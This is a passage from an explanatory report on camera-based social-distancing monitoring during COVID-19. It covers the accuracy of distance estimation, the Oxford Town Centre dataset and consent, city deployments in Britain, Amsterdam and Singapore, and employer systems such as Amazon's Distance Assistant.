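Seker and colleagues wanted to study distancing in press and family photographs, which is harder than using a fixed security camera because nobody can calibrate the camera afterwards. Their software estimated how far away each person was from the apparent length of the torso, the width of the shoulders or the gap between the pupils, assuming everyone was the size of an average adult. With the three widest lenses, which show whole bodies, the error was between 20% and 23%. With a 200-millimetre lens it was 54%, since many of those pictures show faces but no torsos. Using shoulder width alone produced an average error of 166% because this method,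 like *SD-Measure*, goes wrong when people turn.

Seker and colleagues then scored their software in the usual way, by whether it recognised pairs who were too close:

| Minimum distance | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.39 |
| 1.5 m | 0.61 |
| 2 m | 0.81 |
| 3 m | 0.90 |

Each test used the same software and photographs. Many of the volunteers were slightly more than a metre apart and the software tended to underestimate distances, so it raised many false alarms under a one-metre rule. A vendor could have advertised the software as good in England, even though it would have been useless under the distance rule in France. An F1 score for breaches therefore means little unless we know the distance rule and roughly how far apart the people in the test were.

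A fixed camera above a carefully measured floor can do better than this, but Yang and colleagues' calibrated system still had an average error of 0.59 metres on the Oxford street. Distant people are seen at a shallow angle, so a small error in locating their feet in the image becomes a large error in their position on the ground.

With a camera four metres up, the feet of a person 20 metres away are 11.3 degrees below the horizontal. The software in effect calculates the distance by dividing the camera's height by the tangent of this angle, and 4 / tan 11.3° gives 20 metres. If it places the feet 0.25 degrees too high, it overestimates the distance by about 0.45 metres. In the example camera's image, that 0.25-degree error is four or five pixels, roughly the height of an ankle on a figure 85 pixels tall.

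An error in a person's estimated distance from the camera matters more when two people are lined up one behind the other than when they are side by side. If two people stand side by side, two metres apart, and the software places one of them 0.45 metres too far back, it measures the gap as 2.05 metres. If one stands directly behind the other, the same error makes the gap 1.55 metres when the nearer person is misplaced, or 2.45 metres when the farther one is. A camera that tips by a quarter of a degree causes less error than a badly drawn box around one person, because it shifts everyone's estimated position in the same direction. The measured gap between people 20 and 22 metres away then changes by only nine centimetres.

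Errors of this size matter mainly when people stand near the distance limit, as people trying to follow a rule tend to do, and as they did in the Brisbane experiment. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.45 metres. Under a two-metre rule, the software would then report a pair standing 2.2 metres apart as a breach about one time in three, and miss a pair standing 1.8 metres apart just as often.

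Measurement errors can distort a full day's count less than they distort individual alarms. Over a day, false breaches and missed ones partly cancel out, and a camera that always measures a little short still allows a comparison between Monday and Tuesday. Individual alarms are not averaged in this way, so a worker standing 2.2 metres from a colleague can still get a false warning.

### When does a short distance matter?

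Even perfect measurements would not settle whether two people should have been farther apart. Cristani, Del Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The Visual Social Distancing Problem*, argued that software also needs to account for why people are close. Their examples were a family out walking, a carer with a frail person, somebody helping a stranger in trouble, and workers in protective equipment. They warned that without this context, false alarms would be numerous enough to cancel out any benefit of the technology. Punn and colleagues worried that a large number of false alarms could cause discomfort and panic among the people being watched.

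Cristani and colleagues proposed sorting short distances between people in steps. The software would first ignore the few that last only some frames, since its measurements are inexact. It would then check whether short distances are widespread, as in a crowded airport corridor, or persistent, meaning the same people stay close together for some time.

The next step is to classify the gathering, using categories from the sociologists Erving Goffman and Adam Kendon. In an unfocused gathering, such as a queue, people are together only by circumstance. In a common-focused gathering, they are looking at the same thing, such as a departures board. In a jointly focused gathering, they are engaged with one another, usually in conversation.

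This classification is useful because each case calls for a different response. Floor markings can spread out a queue or the people reading a departures board, whereas a loudspeaker would only annoy them. An audible warning makes more sense for people who have chosen to stand and talk. Aghaei and colleagues ran their system in a shop for an hour and found that most of the breaches were around an exhibit in the main entrance. A manager could deal with that by moving the exhibit, without knowing who any of the customers were.

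Cristani and colleagues wanted the closest attention paid to jointly focused groups, because their members are close by choice. But couples and families are also likely to have long conversations at close range, so they could set off individual alarms. Better cameras would not solve this problem. The researchers proposed estimating people's ages, reasoning that a small group with children is probably a family. They admitted that this technology was still at an early stage. It would not help with two adults, and it would require examining people far more closely than measuring distance does.

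The software of 2020 could not handle other parts of the scheme either. Cristani and colleagues knew of no proper work on medium-sized gatherings, from seven people up to somewhere between 12 and 30. When people were moving, software could reliably distinguish only between small and large groups.

Rezaei and Azarmi used a much simpler substitute, treating two people as a couple if they were less than a metre apart for more than five seconds. This rule can mistake strangers in a queue, or people passing each other, for couples. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second who overtakes a slower walker doing 1.1, with 60 centimetres between them, is within a metre of that person for 5.3 seconds, so the software would exempt them as a couple. It would also exempt two friends from different households who walk that close together, whether or not the local rules allow it. A mother and her teenage son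 walking 1.2 metres apart would not be exempt, and would stay red for as long as they were in view.

The software also takes five seconds to exempt a real couple. *Oxford Town Center Dataset*, a description of the video's labels on the code-sharing site GitHub, lists 230 people and 71,460 boxes in 4,500 frames. At 25 frames a second, the average person is visible for about 12 seconds. Unless the software goes back and corrects its earlier results, it therefore counts a couple as a breach for the first five of those 12 seconds. If the tracker loses one of them behind a passer-by and assigns a new number, the five-second wait starts again.

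Rezaei and Azarmi reported an accuracy of 98.7% for couples. This cannot mean that 98.7% of the pairs were really couples, because the video's labels include only a number for each person and boxes around the head and body, with no record of who was with whom. Aghaei and colleagues still listed recognising families among the unsolved problems when their system was already running in offices, airports and shopping centres.

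### The people in the Oxford video

Many of these results rely on the same footage, which probably predates the pandemic by more than a decade. Adam Harvey, an artist and researcher who investigates the origins of images used to develop surveillance software, traced it in *Oxford Town Centre* (2021) to what was apparently a public security camera at the corner of Cornmarket Street and Market Street. He estimated from a sale notice and the jumpers in a shop window that it was recorded in late November or early December, probably in 2007.

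Ben Benfold and Ian Reid at the University of Oxford published the video in 2009, when they were working on software that follows people's heads to estimate where they are looking. Harvey confirmed that more than 60 later research projects used it, including some by Amazon, Disney and Huawei. In 2020, a group in Zagreb used it to test software that classifies people as male or female from the positions of their joints.

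LandingAI used the video to develop its workplace detector and to demonstrate it on YouTube in April 2020, although the video shows a shopping street, which looks little like a factory. Other developers, including the companies Airpix and JoltVision, soon posted similar demonstrations using the same video. It was convenient because it came with labels and a calibration file, so they didn't have to measure a street themselves. But it was filmed more than a decade before COVID-19, when pedestrians had no reason to keep their distance. Developers could use it to show that their software drew red boxes around people who were close together, but not to test how well the software worked when people were trying to stay two metres apart.

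Harvey's figure of about 2,200 people in the video is probably far too high. If it were right, given the 150,000 appearances that Rezaei and Azarmi counted, each person would have been in view for an average of less than three seconds, long enough to walk about four metres. The 230 people in about the first three minutes of labelled footage suggest a total of around 400.

The people filmed apparently did not consent. Harvey infers this because they behave naturally, which is not conclusive, since people can ignore a camera they know about. Still, it is hard to see how researchers could have asked everyone who walked past an ordinary street camera, and Harvey found no sign that they tried.

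The Zurich footage raises a similar question about consent. *The WILDTRACK Seven-Camera HD Dataset*, another page of Harvey's project, describes it as surveillance video of students outside the university. The researchers said they had put up signs, but Harvey doubts that this amounted to consent, and noticed one student giving a camera the middle finger before walking away. Seker and colleagues instead used five volunteers who signed agreements, and blotted out any passers-by. This made their test much smaller, with no crowds.

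Harvey's project had already drawn attention to the Oxford video before the pandemic. In June 2019, Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down* listed it among the collections he had documented, and reported that Microsoft, Duke University and Stanford University had withdrawn three others. Harvey writes in *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created “In the Wild”* (2021) that the video's website went offline in June 2020, two months after LandingAI's demonstration, "with no announcement or apology from the researchers". It is therefore unknown whether the sudden attention had anything to do with it.

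Researchers kept using the video after the website was taken down. Rezaei and Azarmi's paper, which cites death figures from October 2020, relies on it throughout, and Aghaei and colleagues released a new set of distance labels for it later that year. Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, lists a copy of the video with the original labels and calibration file.

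## Where were they used in streets, stations and parks?

Public authorities that measured distances between people in 2020 mostly wanted statistics, such as how crowded a street was or where a pavement was too narrow. A few displayed or broadcast warnings to passers-by. Police forces flew drones over streets and parks, but an officer usually watched the video and judged distances by eye. No authority is known to have fined anyone because software measured people as too close together.

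### Traffic sensors in British cities

VivaCity published its first figures on 23 March 2020, the day the British government announced a lockdown. Its *Update on COVID-19 impact on travel* (2020) drew on 78 sensors in Oxford owned by Oxfordshire County Council. Within a week, pedestrian numbers had fallen by 45%, but the number of times two pedestrians came within two metres of each other had fallen by only 28%. The company concluded that those still going out were not keeping their distance.

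The figures don't show that. If everybody walked alone, a 45% drop in pedestrians would cut chance encounters by about 70%, because the number of possible pairs falls with the square of the number of people. But couples and families stay together even on empty streets, and the March release doesn't mention adjusting for them. For a larger analysis in June, VivaCity removed any pair who stayed less than three metres apart for at least 60% of their tracked path. The company admitted that this also removed people from different households who stopped to chat.

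The June analysis used 363 sensors, including 107 in residential areas, 67 in city centres and 91 beside canals. The sensors discarded the video and kept only each person's path. In city centres, pedestrian numbers had dropped to about 25% of their earlier level and encounters to about 5%. With a quarter of the pedestrians, chance encounters would fall to about 6% even if nobody tried to keep apart, so emptier streets explain nearly all of the drop. VivaCity thought that changes in how people behaved on the street had also played a small part.

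It is less clear how many sensors were reporting to the government. VivaCity (2020) put the number at about 100 in a notice of 28 May. But in *Using AI to assess the success of social distancing*, an article by the government-backed innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, VivaCity's chief operating officer, Peter Mildon, claimed 450 sites within a week of the lockdown. The often-repeated figure of more than 1,000 comes from an Evening Standard report that VivaCity summarised, and it covers all the sensors the company had installed in the country. According to the same report, the government received the distancing data once a month.

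Accounts of what the government did with the data also conflict. In May, VivaCity wrote that several departments were using it directly in their response to the virus. Innovate UK, a public funding agency, had just given the company a grant to distinguish households from strangers, measure how long encounters lasted and help direct enforcement to the places with the most encounters. The grant was worth £49,481, according to the Daily Mail's October 2020 investigation, *Fury as traffic flow cameras secretly monitor pedestrians for social distancing*. By then, a company spokesman told the newspaper that the sensors could not tell households from strangers and so could not be part of enforcement. A source at the Department for Transport said the data was not informing decisions on coronavirus measures.

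Some of the cities had hardly been involved. Manchester and Liverpool told the Daily Mail that nobody had consulted them about the new use of the sensors and that they had seen no data. Oxfordshire had received reports that it could use to find pinch points, but was not actively monitoring them. None of the councils the newspaper contacted had held a public consultation. *Revealed* (O'Malley, 2021) reports that Nottingham's council, whose city had about 100 of the cameras, said it had not used any of the data, had no plans to, and would not collect such data in future.

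VivaCity's monitoring went on for months, but nobody on the street received a warning. The best-documented use of its distance figures is the Behavioural Insights Team's analysis of the two-metre rule.

### London's traffic cameras

London's Project Odysseus had more visible results. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, already had a team that counted vehicles on traffic cameras to predict air pollution. The Greater London Authority, the city's regional government, asked the team to help with the pandemic, according to a case study by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. (The case study was part of a partnership with Microsoft, which supplied the project's cloud computing.)

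*Near Real-Time Social Distance Estimation in London* (Walsh, Kesa and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system took a ten-second clip every few minutes from each of 912 cameras whose pictures were already public. The team ran person detection on about 220,000 clips a day, then deleted them. The low resolution made it hard to recognise a face.

The team selected 504 cameras in inner London for measuring distances. For these cameras, people marked 3,298 fixed objects, such as traffic lights and telephone boxes, and matched them to their real positions. The team also used London buses, which are 4.95 metres tall, to estimate the cameras' heights. The typical error in locating an object was still about 82 centimetres. In a test on labelled pictures from the cameras, the detector found only 57% of the people and vehicles.

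Keeping the system running outdoors for 18 months brought other problems. Wind gradually turned cameras away from the street, leaves grew in front of them, and people sprayed graffiti on them. The team wrote software to detect when a view had changed, and discarded about 40% of its 23.8 billion detections because the camera was badly positioned or its view was too unstable. The Open Data Institute noted that some experimental parts of the project never worked well enough to use.

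The Greater London Authority and Transport for London could look up the results online. They also received daily reports during the lockdowns, according to the University of Cambridge's *Project Odysseus*. Transport for London said it made more than 700 changes to the streets at the height of the first wave, such as moving bus stops, widening pavements and closing parking bays, and that the tool provided "key data". This is the best evidence that an authority acted on distance monitoring in public places, although Transport for London might have made many of the changes anyway.

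Walsh and colleagues compared the average distance between pedestrians before and after three of the pavement extensions:

| Location | Pavement before | Area added | Average distance before | Average distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borough High Street | 50.2 m² | 40.2 m² | 1.33 m | 1.50 m |
| East Road | 43.0 m² | 20.5 m² | 1.21 m | 1.25 m |
| A10, near Tyssen Road | 153.1 m² | 100.3 m² | 0.73 m | 0.93 m |

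They took this as a sign that the policy was effective. The increases are plausible, since people with more room can spread out. But an increase of four centimetres on East Road is very small for a pavement enlarged by almost half. The comparison also included no unwidened streets, so a change in the number or kind of pedestrians could have produced some of the difference.

The equipment for such a project can be inexpensive where cameras already exist. When university researchers used New York's traffic cameras to measure distances between pedestrians, storage and networking for 68 cameras cost an estimated $1,663 a year, according to the US Department of Transportation's *The Cost To Implement Video Data Storage and Networking Services* (2021). Both that project and the test by Ghasemi and colleagues at Columbia were research, not city monitoring programmes.

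### Cities that counted people instead

Several projects associated with distancing only counted how many people were present. On 1 April, Voxel51 (2020) launched its Physical Distancing Index, a free website that scored some of the world's best-known public places. It initially covered seven locations, including Times Square, Abbey Road in London and a beach in Fort Lauderdale. Security Today (2020) reported that the software calculated each score every 15 minutes by counting the objects in the frame. Such a count would be the same whether two people stood close together or on opposite pavements.

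The index could still show when a place filled up, as in Dublin on St Patrick's Day. In the University of Michigan's *Live public street cams are tracking social distancing* (2020), Jason Corso, the head of Voxel51, said the aim was to improve public awareness. He also hoped municipalities would use the scores to see how they were doing, but there is no sign that any city acted on them.

Newcastle's work began with measuring the distances between people and moved to counting them. In April, Das and James (2020), in *How to use smart city technology to measure social distancing*, proposed using their software to find bottlenecks where people could not stay two metres apart. Newcastle University's *New website to check if the city centre is busy* (2020) described the service that opened to the public in July, which used traffic-light colours to show how busy Northumberland Street, the main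 shopping street, was. Red meant many people were there and a visitor might want to wait, and green meant there was room to keep apart. The university ran the site with the city council and a local business organisation, and it had more than 25,000 visits within weeks.

Cameras supplied the counts, which the site updated every five minutes. Manual counting would have cost too much over long periods, and radar was less accurate in dense crowds. Under the Urban Observatory's *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, a template for the project's privacy assessment, the operators would store the counts and one still picture every five minutes, and normally delete the picture within an hour. The template classes the processing as high-risk because it systematically monitors a public place with AI, and calls for a review of any use beyond the pandemic before the end of 2021.

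Amsterdam was counting crowds before the pandemic. NL Times' *Busy Amsterdam Christmas prompts city to monitor crowds* (2017) reported on smart cameras and WiFi sensors that measured pedestrian traffic during the Christmas season. A later camera system ran from 2019 to 2021, according to *Public Eye*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. It counted people on Dam Square, on the boulevard beside the Arena stadium and at the Marineterrein, a waterfront site. City staff saw only the numbers, and could respond by putting up route signs or making a street one-way for pedestrians. The system deleted its video after counting, except for a few hundred pictures per site used to train the software. Euronews' *Smart thinking* (2021) gave concerns about social distancing as one reason for the trial, but these cannot have been the original reason because the system started before the pandemic.

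Research from Amsterdam suggests that a city loses less than one might expect by counting people instead of measuring the distances between them. For *One Year of Social Distancing Behavior on the Streets of Amsterdam* (2021), Bernasco, Liebst and colleagues obtained footage from 57 municipal cameras through the police, with the public prosecutor's permission. They took one still picture an hour from each camera, between 9 am and 8 pm on Thursdays and Saturdays, which gave 40,895 pictures from March 2020 to January 2021. Software counted the people and the pairs less than 1.5 metres apart.

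The number of people and the number of close contacts rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.81, so the first statistically accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the second. A manager deciding when to divert pedestrians could therefore just count people. The rest of the variation matters more to somebody who wants to know whether people are trying to obey the rule. But Bernasco and colleagues could not tell who lived together, so they could not answer that question.

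The city paid for part of this research. The monitoring continued into the summer of 2021, when the *1.5 Meter Monitor* (2021), a factsheet from NSCR, the Dutch crime research institute where the team worked, examined whether people were still complying. The researchers recommended managing crowds at busy times but did not report whether Amsterdam acted on this advice.

In stations, too, the systems were used mainly to collect statistics. Researchers measured distances between people at a Dutch railway station. Cameras at Châtelet-Les Halles in the Paris metro and on buses in Cannes counted face masks, according to *Mask Monitor* by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

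### Screens and robots that warned people

Amsterdam also had a system that warned people directly. The University of Amsterdam's *ABS PhD student takes to the streets with 1,5 metre monitor* (2021) describes a camera and screen built by a team under Maarten Sukel, who led AI work for the city. People saw themselves on the screen with smileys over their faces, green if they were far enough from others, orange if they were getting close and red if they were too close. The team first tested it at the entrance to the public library, then planned to put a three-by-five-metre screen on a lorry and park it on Dam Square for Black Friday.

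The software stored nothing. At each new place, the team had to work out what 1.5 metres looked like, for example by counting paving stones. The software couldn't recognise households, so it marked families with red faces, but Sukel didn't mind because this got people talking about distancing. That is a fair defence here, because a false alarm from a screen that keeps no record does a family very little harm, though the same mistake would be serious in a system that called the police.

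Singapore's robot dog received far more attention, but it did not measure distances between visitors. On 8 May 2020, the National Parks Board and the government's digital technology group announced a two-week trial of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in Bishan-Ang Mo Kio Park. An operator would steer it remotely along a three-kilometre stretch at off-peak hours while it played a recorded reminder to keep apart (NParks and SNDGG, 2020). At least one parks officer would walk with it.

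Spot's cameras estimated how many visitors were in the park, without recognising or tracking individuals. Its sensors detected anyone within one metre to stop the robot bumping into people. The parks board also used 30 drones to check how crowded its parks were and published visitor levels on a website. Spot's message was friendly and the robot issued no fines itself, but according to Arab News' *Roaming ‘robodog’ politely tells Singapore park goers to keep apart* (2020), breaking Singapore's lockdown rules could bring heavy fines or jail.

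The agencies said they would consider using Spot at peak hours and in other parks if the trial succeeded. They do not appear to have published data on whether visitors stood farther apart when the robot walked by.

O-R3, a small wheeled robot, was less famous but used for longer. It began patrolling Singapore's Bedok and Pandan reservoirs in April and was still there in October, according to Victoria (2020), writing for the country's media and technology regulator. It broadcast distancing messages in four languages. The national water agency had tested it for surveillance of its plants and reservoirs before the pandemic, then used it for distancing patrols.

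### Police drones and camera cars

Rotterdam sent out two camera cars in April 2020 to enforce the rules on groups and distance in parks and squares. The cars transmitted live pictures to a control room, where operators judged whether people were breaking the rules and could call enforcement officers or the police, according to POLIS's *Rotterdam uses camera car for compliance with corona rules* (2020). The announcement doesn't mention distance-measuring software or the number of fines.

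Schippers (2020) wrote in *Coronavirus* that police in many countries were using drones to monitor lockdowns and encourage distancing. Police in Paris did so until a court stopped the flights in May. DroneDJ's *India is aggressively employing drones to enforce coronavirus lockdowns* (2020) reported that police in Delhi flew drones through narrow alleys and used loudspeakers to order people to go home or keep their distance in queues. Police in Gujarat watched live pictures on a dashboard, according to the Indian Department of Science and Technology's *DST supported startup offers digital platform to monitor ground level situations*.

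Punjab may have come closest to automatic enforcement. In early April 2020, the state government announced that police drones had covered ten districts in two days (Directorate of Information and Public Relations, Punjab, *Punjab Police deploys drones to intensify surveillance against curfew violators*, 2020). Enforcing the curfew did not require measuring distances, since being outside could itself be an offence. But Amarjot Singh, the founder of Skylark Labs, said at an industry event that his company's software also calculated the distances between people seen from the drones and alerted the police to those standing too close (CIOL, *How Punjab Police used AI-assisted drones during Covid*). This is a vendor's description of its own product, and there are no public figures for how many alerts were correct or what the police did about them.

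Journalists who searched police websites and news reports found that at least 40 of the roughly 1,100 US law enforcement agencies that owned drones had used them for purposes related to the coronavirus. Stateline's *Did that drone just tell us to stay 6 feet apart* (2020) describes flights over parks to check for distancing, messages telling crowds to disperse, and a drone used to invite people in a homeless encampment to have a free health check. These uses needed a pilot, a camera and a loudspeaker, but no distance-measuring software.

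### The drone that Westport rejected

On 21 April 2020, the police department in Westport, a Connecticut town of 28,000 people near New York, announced that it was testing a drone from the company Draganfly to monitor social distancing and identify possible symptoms of the virus. The department named beaches, train stations, parks and shopping centres as places to use the drone, and promised not to fly it over private yards or use face recognition. Draganfly claimed that its system could measure distancing, heart rate and breathing rate, and detect fever, coughing and sneezing. According to Automotive Fleet, the company said the system could detect infectious conditions from 190 feet away.

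Protesters gathered outside the police station the next day, and the Connecticut branch of the American Civil Liberties Union issued a critical statement. On 23 April, the Westport Police Department (2020) withdrew from the project. Jim Marpe, the town's elected leader, said the announcement had been "perhaps misinterpreted" and had raised many questions. The police chief, Foti Koskinas, still saw potential in the technology and hoped to take part in future projects once the department was convinced they were right for the town.

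DroneXL's *Draganfly pandemic drone trial* (2020), citing VentureBeat, reported that Westport had already completed the first of three phases in a planned 60-day trial, and that nobody had used this software to monitor a crowd from a drone before. Draganfly planned three to seven more trials in the United States. No accuracy results from the Westport flights seem to have been published, and the town never used the drone for routine monitoring.

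A video of the drone was nevertheless circulating on Instagram more than three years later, as if the drone were still scanning residents for COVID-19. The police told PolitiFact that they were not using drones for this purpose (*No, there aren’t COVID-19 monitoring drones in Connecticut*).

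## How did employers use them?

Workplaces became one of the main markets for distance monitoring. Factories, warehouses and building sites that stayed open in 2020 needed people on the premises, many already had security cameras, and their managers wanted to show insurers and regulators that staff were following the rules. A city that measured the distances between pedestrians could widen a pavement or put up a sign, but an employer could also change somebody's shift or fire them.

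Construction employers risked being shut down. By late April, 13 US states had suspended certain kinds of building projects and three had stopped construction completely, according to *Workers of the World, Don't Unite*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI.

Offices were a less promising market because most people who could work from home were still doing so. Claims Journal's *Offices Resort to Sensors in Futile Attempts to Keep Workers Apart* (2020) cited an estimate that about 20% of employees expected to be back in the office after Labor Day in September. Some companies installed elaborate sensors for these employees, but the data often only confirmed that modern offices put people too close together.

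### What managers bought

Reuters' *Companies bet on AI cameras to track social distancing, limit liability* covers 16 video-analysis companies, many of them start-ups with annual revenue of a few million dollars. Their systems could produce daily reports that managers could use to correct recurring problems.

Pepper Construction, the Chicago firm that feared a shutdown, introduced software from Smartvid.io in April at a building project for Oracle in Deerfield, Illinois. Smartvid.io already sold a program that spotted hazards such as a worker near the edge of a raised platform. The new feature alerted supervisors when people stood too close together, sent them a daily summary, and let them watch the video with the breaches marked. Jen Suerth, a Pepper vice president, planned to look for trends and remind crews about them at their regular safety talks. She called the accuracy "really high",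 but the software had hardly been tested on the site, where so few people were working that it had not yet flagged any crowding.

Other customers were still planning their use of the technology. Samarth Diamond, which employed 4,000 people at a polishing factory in Gujarat, India, intended to use software from Glimpse Analytics once the factory reopened. Its manager, Parth Patel, wanted to find where workers bunched together and change procedures there. He also expected the results to help show the authorities that the factory was following the rules. Patel trusted the technology because his family had used similar software in its supermarkets to count female shoppers and decide where to stock dresses. Counting shoppers is much easier, since it doesn't require knowing how far apart they are.

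RPT Realty, an American owner of shopping centres, planned to track distancing at two sites in Michigan. It also wanted to check whether tenants at five malls were obeying occupancy limits, so the cameras would monitor shopkeepers as well as customers.

Prices were low enough for a small business. Actuate, a New York start-up, charged from $10 a month per camera, according to WABC's *AI cameras may help businesses, schools maintain social distancing* (2020). Its daily reports listed how often people came within six feet of each other, for how long and where, and customers could also ask for immediate alerts. Carnegie Mellon University reported that Zensors offered its software free until 1 June to essential businesses, hospitals and governments. AI Singapore, a national research programme, worked with HP to install its distance checker in an HP factory, according to the programme's guide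 *Social Distancing*.

In KVIA's *Going back to work or school?*, which carries the full CNN report of 28 July, Actuate's chief technology officer, Ben Ziomek, said the software was accurate to "well within a foot" (30 centimetres), but he gave no test results. The calibrated system that Yang and colleagues tested on the Oxford video had an average error of about twice that distance.

Vendors and employers also decided what counted as a violation. Actuate's software was meant to ignore people passing in a corridor and report those who stopped to talk. At a factory in Peru that used Camio's software, managers asked employees not to walk down corridors together. WaterRower, an American maker of rowing machines, could set how close workers had to be, and for how many seconds, before its system reported a violation. Two factories with the same layout and equally careful workers could therefore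 report very different numbers of violations.

### Amazon's two systems

Amazon used distance monitoring in two ways. It first applied AI to footage from cameras in its buildings to help site leaders find busy areas and take further measures there. Amazon described this system only briefly, without giving accuracy figures or explaining whether a manager could go back and watch a particular breach.

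Amazon's other system, the Distance Assistant, showed its results directly to workers. The company announced it on 16 June 2020. Each unit had a camera, depth sensors, a local computer and a 50-inch screen, and needed only an ordinary electrical outlet. Amazon placed the units at entrances and other highly visible spots. Workers walking past saw themselves on the screen with green circles around them if they were at least six feet from others, and red circles if they were closer.

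Amazon compared the device to the roadside signs that show drivers their speed, which may persuade them to slow down. The comparison is fair as long as nobody keeps the readings, because a sign used to issue fines would be a different kind of device.

The company also published the code so that anyone with a computer and a camera could build a version. But without depth sensors, that version would have to estimate distances from a single image.

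Amazon does not appear to have published how many units it installed worldwide. In June 2020 it had a "handful" running and planned to add hundreds within a few weeks. Two hundred would have been about one for each of its more than 175 fulfilment centres (its large warehouses). By February 2021, MHD Supply Chain's *Amazon deploys Distance Assistant technology in its Australian fulfilment centres* (2021) reported units in busy areas of warehouses and delivery stations across Australia, where the set distance was two metres. Amazon did not say how many it had installed there.

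An Amazon spokesperson told VentureBeat that the goal was to find further ways of improving distancing, not to help managers spot violations. A screen that only shows workers their own distance cannot show where a warehouse needs changing unless someone collects the results, so the footage analysis fits the spokesperson's description better.

Amazon announced the device after thousands of its employees had signed a petition for better safety measures and more sick leave. Two weeks before the announcement, some workers had sued the company, alleging that its practices in effect forced them to break distancing rules (Wired, *Amazon Touts AI for Social Distancing Amid Worker Complaints*, 2020).

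The most detailed union reply came a year later in *The Amazon Panopticon*, a guide that Delfanti, Radovac and Walker (2021) wrote for UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions. They called the Distance Assistant part of a "facade of compliance". They argued that its data let Amazon follow workers' movements, and that it was a poor substitute for what workers had asked for, including reasonable work rates and adequate sick leave.

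The guide gives no example of Amazon using data from the device against a worker. The only comment it quotes about the device is a shopper's complaint, from a Reddit user who did not look forward to being "barked at by a computer in the checkout line". Amazon's evidence was no better, because it reported that employees valued the immediate feedback but not how many it had asked or what the others thought. The guide is more convincing on work rates and sick leave, which the device could not change.

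The New York Attorney General's office interviewed Amazon warehouse workers about the company's response to the virus, but there is no sign that any lawmaker addressed the Distance Assistant.

### Who sees the result?

The products used similar methods to detect people, but gave the results to different people:

| System | What it produced | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance Assistant | Live picture with coloured circles | Anyone walking past |
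| Amazon's footage analysis | Busy areas of a building | Site leaders |
| Actuate | Daily figures, optional alerts | Building managers and staff |
| Smartvid.io | Alerts, marked video, daily summaries | Construction supervisors |
| WaterRower's system | Live view, e-mail alerts | A designated person at the company |
| Camio | Searchable video clips | Managers; in Peru, the human resources department used the results |

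If two warehouse workers stop 1.5 metres apart for half a minute to deal with a damaged parcel, their circles on a Distance Assistant screen turn red, and they may step back. A supervisor standing nearby could also see this, but if the unit saves nothing, no one can look it up later.

If the system produces only daily totals, a close contact near the packing tables adds one to the total the manager sees. If there are 40 a day, moving the tables might help, and the manager doesn't need to know who was involved.

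With searchable clips, a manager can see which two workers were too close together and replay the scene a week later. Camio's older search software could also find people wearing red or blue, which may be enough to pick out one person on a shift without face recognition.

The Peruvian factory Sudamericana de Fibras began using Camio with its existing cameras in May 2020, in the part of the plant where it finishes acrylic fibre. Its human resources department used the "social distancing collisions" flagged by the software to talk to employees about their behaviour. The factory also asked maintenance workers, who often worked on a machine together, to take turns. Gianfranco Arce, a consultant to the factory, described the system as a way to find and fix problem areas. The factory planned to add the cafeteria next.

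A better detector would have given the human resources department fewer false alarms, but the department would still have decided which employees to speak to. It could not have made that choice if it had received daily totals instead of clips, even with the same detector. Measurement errors also matter more when a manager can connect them to an employee, because the employee may have to explain why a reported breach is wrong.

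Video clips can also help workers, since they may show that a blocked aisle forced two people together. But workers benefit only if they can get the clip, and Camio's dashboard was for the employer.

A manager who knows who works in a particular room at a particular time may still be able to identify people when the results leave out names and faces. Hardi Desai, a developer at the software company SAS, said the WaterRower system gave each person a random number and showed them as a dot. When two people stayed too close for too long, the system e-mailed a designated person at the company.

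### Protection and discipline

Employers justify monitoring as part of their duty to protect staff. A manager can't do much about crowding at the end of a shift without knowing that it happens. Carter Maslan, Camio's chief executive, said that reopening businesses just wanted to know where their "hotspots" were. Ted Long, who oversaw New York City's testing and contact-tracing programme, called Actuate's technology a promising idea.

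Employers could also argue that cameras were less intrusive than wearable trackers. A worker carries a tracker everywhere during a shift, and the employer has to link it to that worker to warn people about an infected colleague. A camera covers only certain places and can measure distances without names. This argument is good for systems that only feed a screen or produce a daily total, but much weaker for searchable video, which can show people's faces and what they were doing, while a simple proximity tracker records only who was near whom.

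The obvious risk for workers was discipline. In April 2020, two months before it announced the Distance Assistant, Amazon told employees they could lose their jobs for intentionally breaking its six-foot rule. They would receive two warnings, and "on the second documented offense, termination may occur", according to the statement in Fox Business' *Amazon to fire employees 'intentionally' violating social distancing after 2 strikes*. CNN's *Amazon says it may fire workers who violate social distancing guidelines* reported complaints from workers that their jobs made the rule impossible to follow.

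Amazon had already cited breaches of distancing rules as a reason for firing Chris Smalls, who organised a walkout over safety at a New York warehouse, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Amazon fired a warehouse worker who organized a walkout*. BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Fired Employee Involved In Workplace Organizing In Minnesota, Sources Say* reports that another worker involved in organising, in Minnesota, received a written warning for breaking the distance rule. He did not deny breaking it, but said crowded warehouses made breaches hard to avoid.

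There is no evidence that distance-monitoring software played a part in either case. But if nearly everyone in a crowded building breaks the distancing rule at some point, a searchable record gives a manager grounds to warn almost anyone, including a worker who has annoyed the company for other reasons. Stanford CIS's *Don't Stand So Close to Me* reports that Gidari, the Stanford privacy expert, saw productivity measurement as another possible use.

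Work quotas make it harder to tell who is responsible for a distancing breach. Delfanti et al. give 100 items an hour as an example of the pace Amazon might expect from a worker collecting goods from the shelves, which leaves 36 seconds for each item. Waiting 18 seconds for a colleague to leave a narrow aisle uses half of that time. A worker who squeezes past instead saves the time but breaks the distance rule, and the camera records the breach without the quota that led to it.

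Amazon partly recognised the conflict. It suspended its productivity targets in March 2020 over concerns that they were incompatible with COVID-19 safety measures, according to Amnesty International's *Amazon, Let Workers Unionize!* (2020). It brought them back ahead of the holiday season, and workers in Britain received a text message saying that measurement would resume on 21 October. Kate Allen, director of Amnesty International UK, said the targets meant that distancing rules "cannot be effectively implemented". Amazon therefore introduced the Distance Assistant during the suspension, when keeping apart should have been easiest, and four months before the pressure to hurry returned.

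### Could workers refuse?

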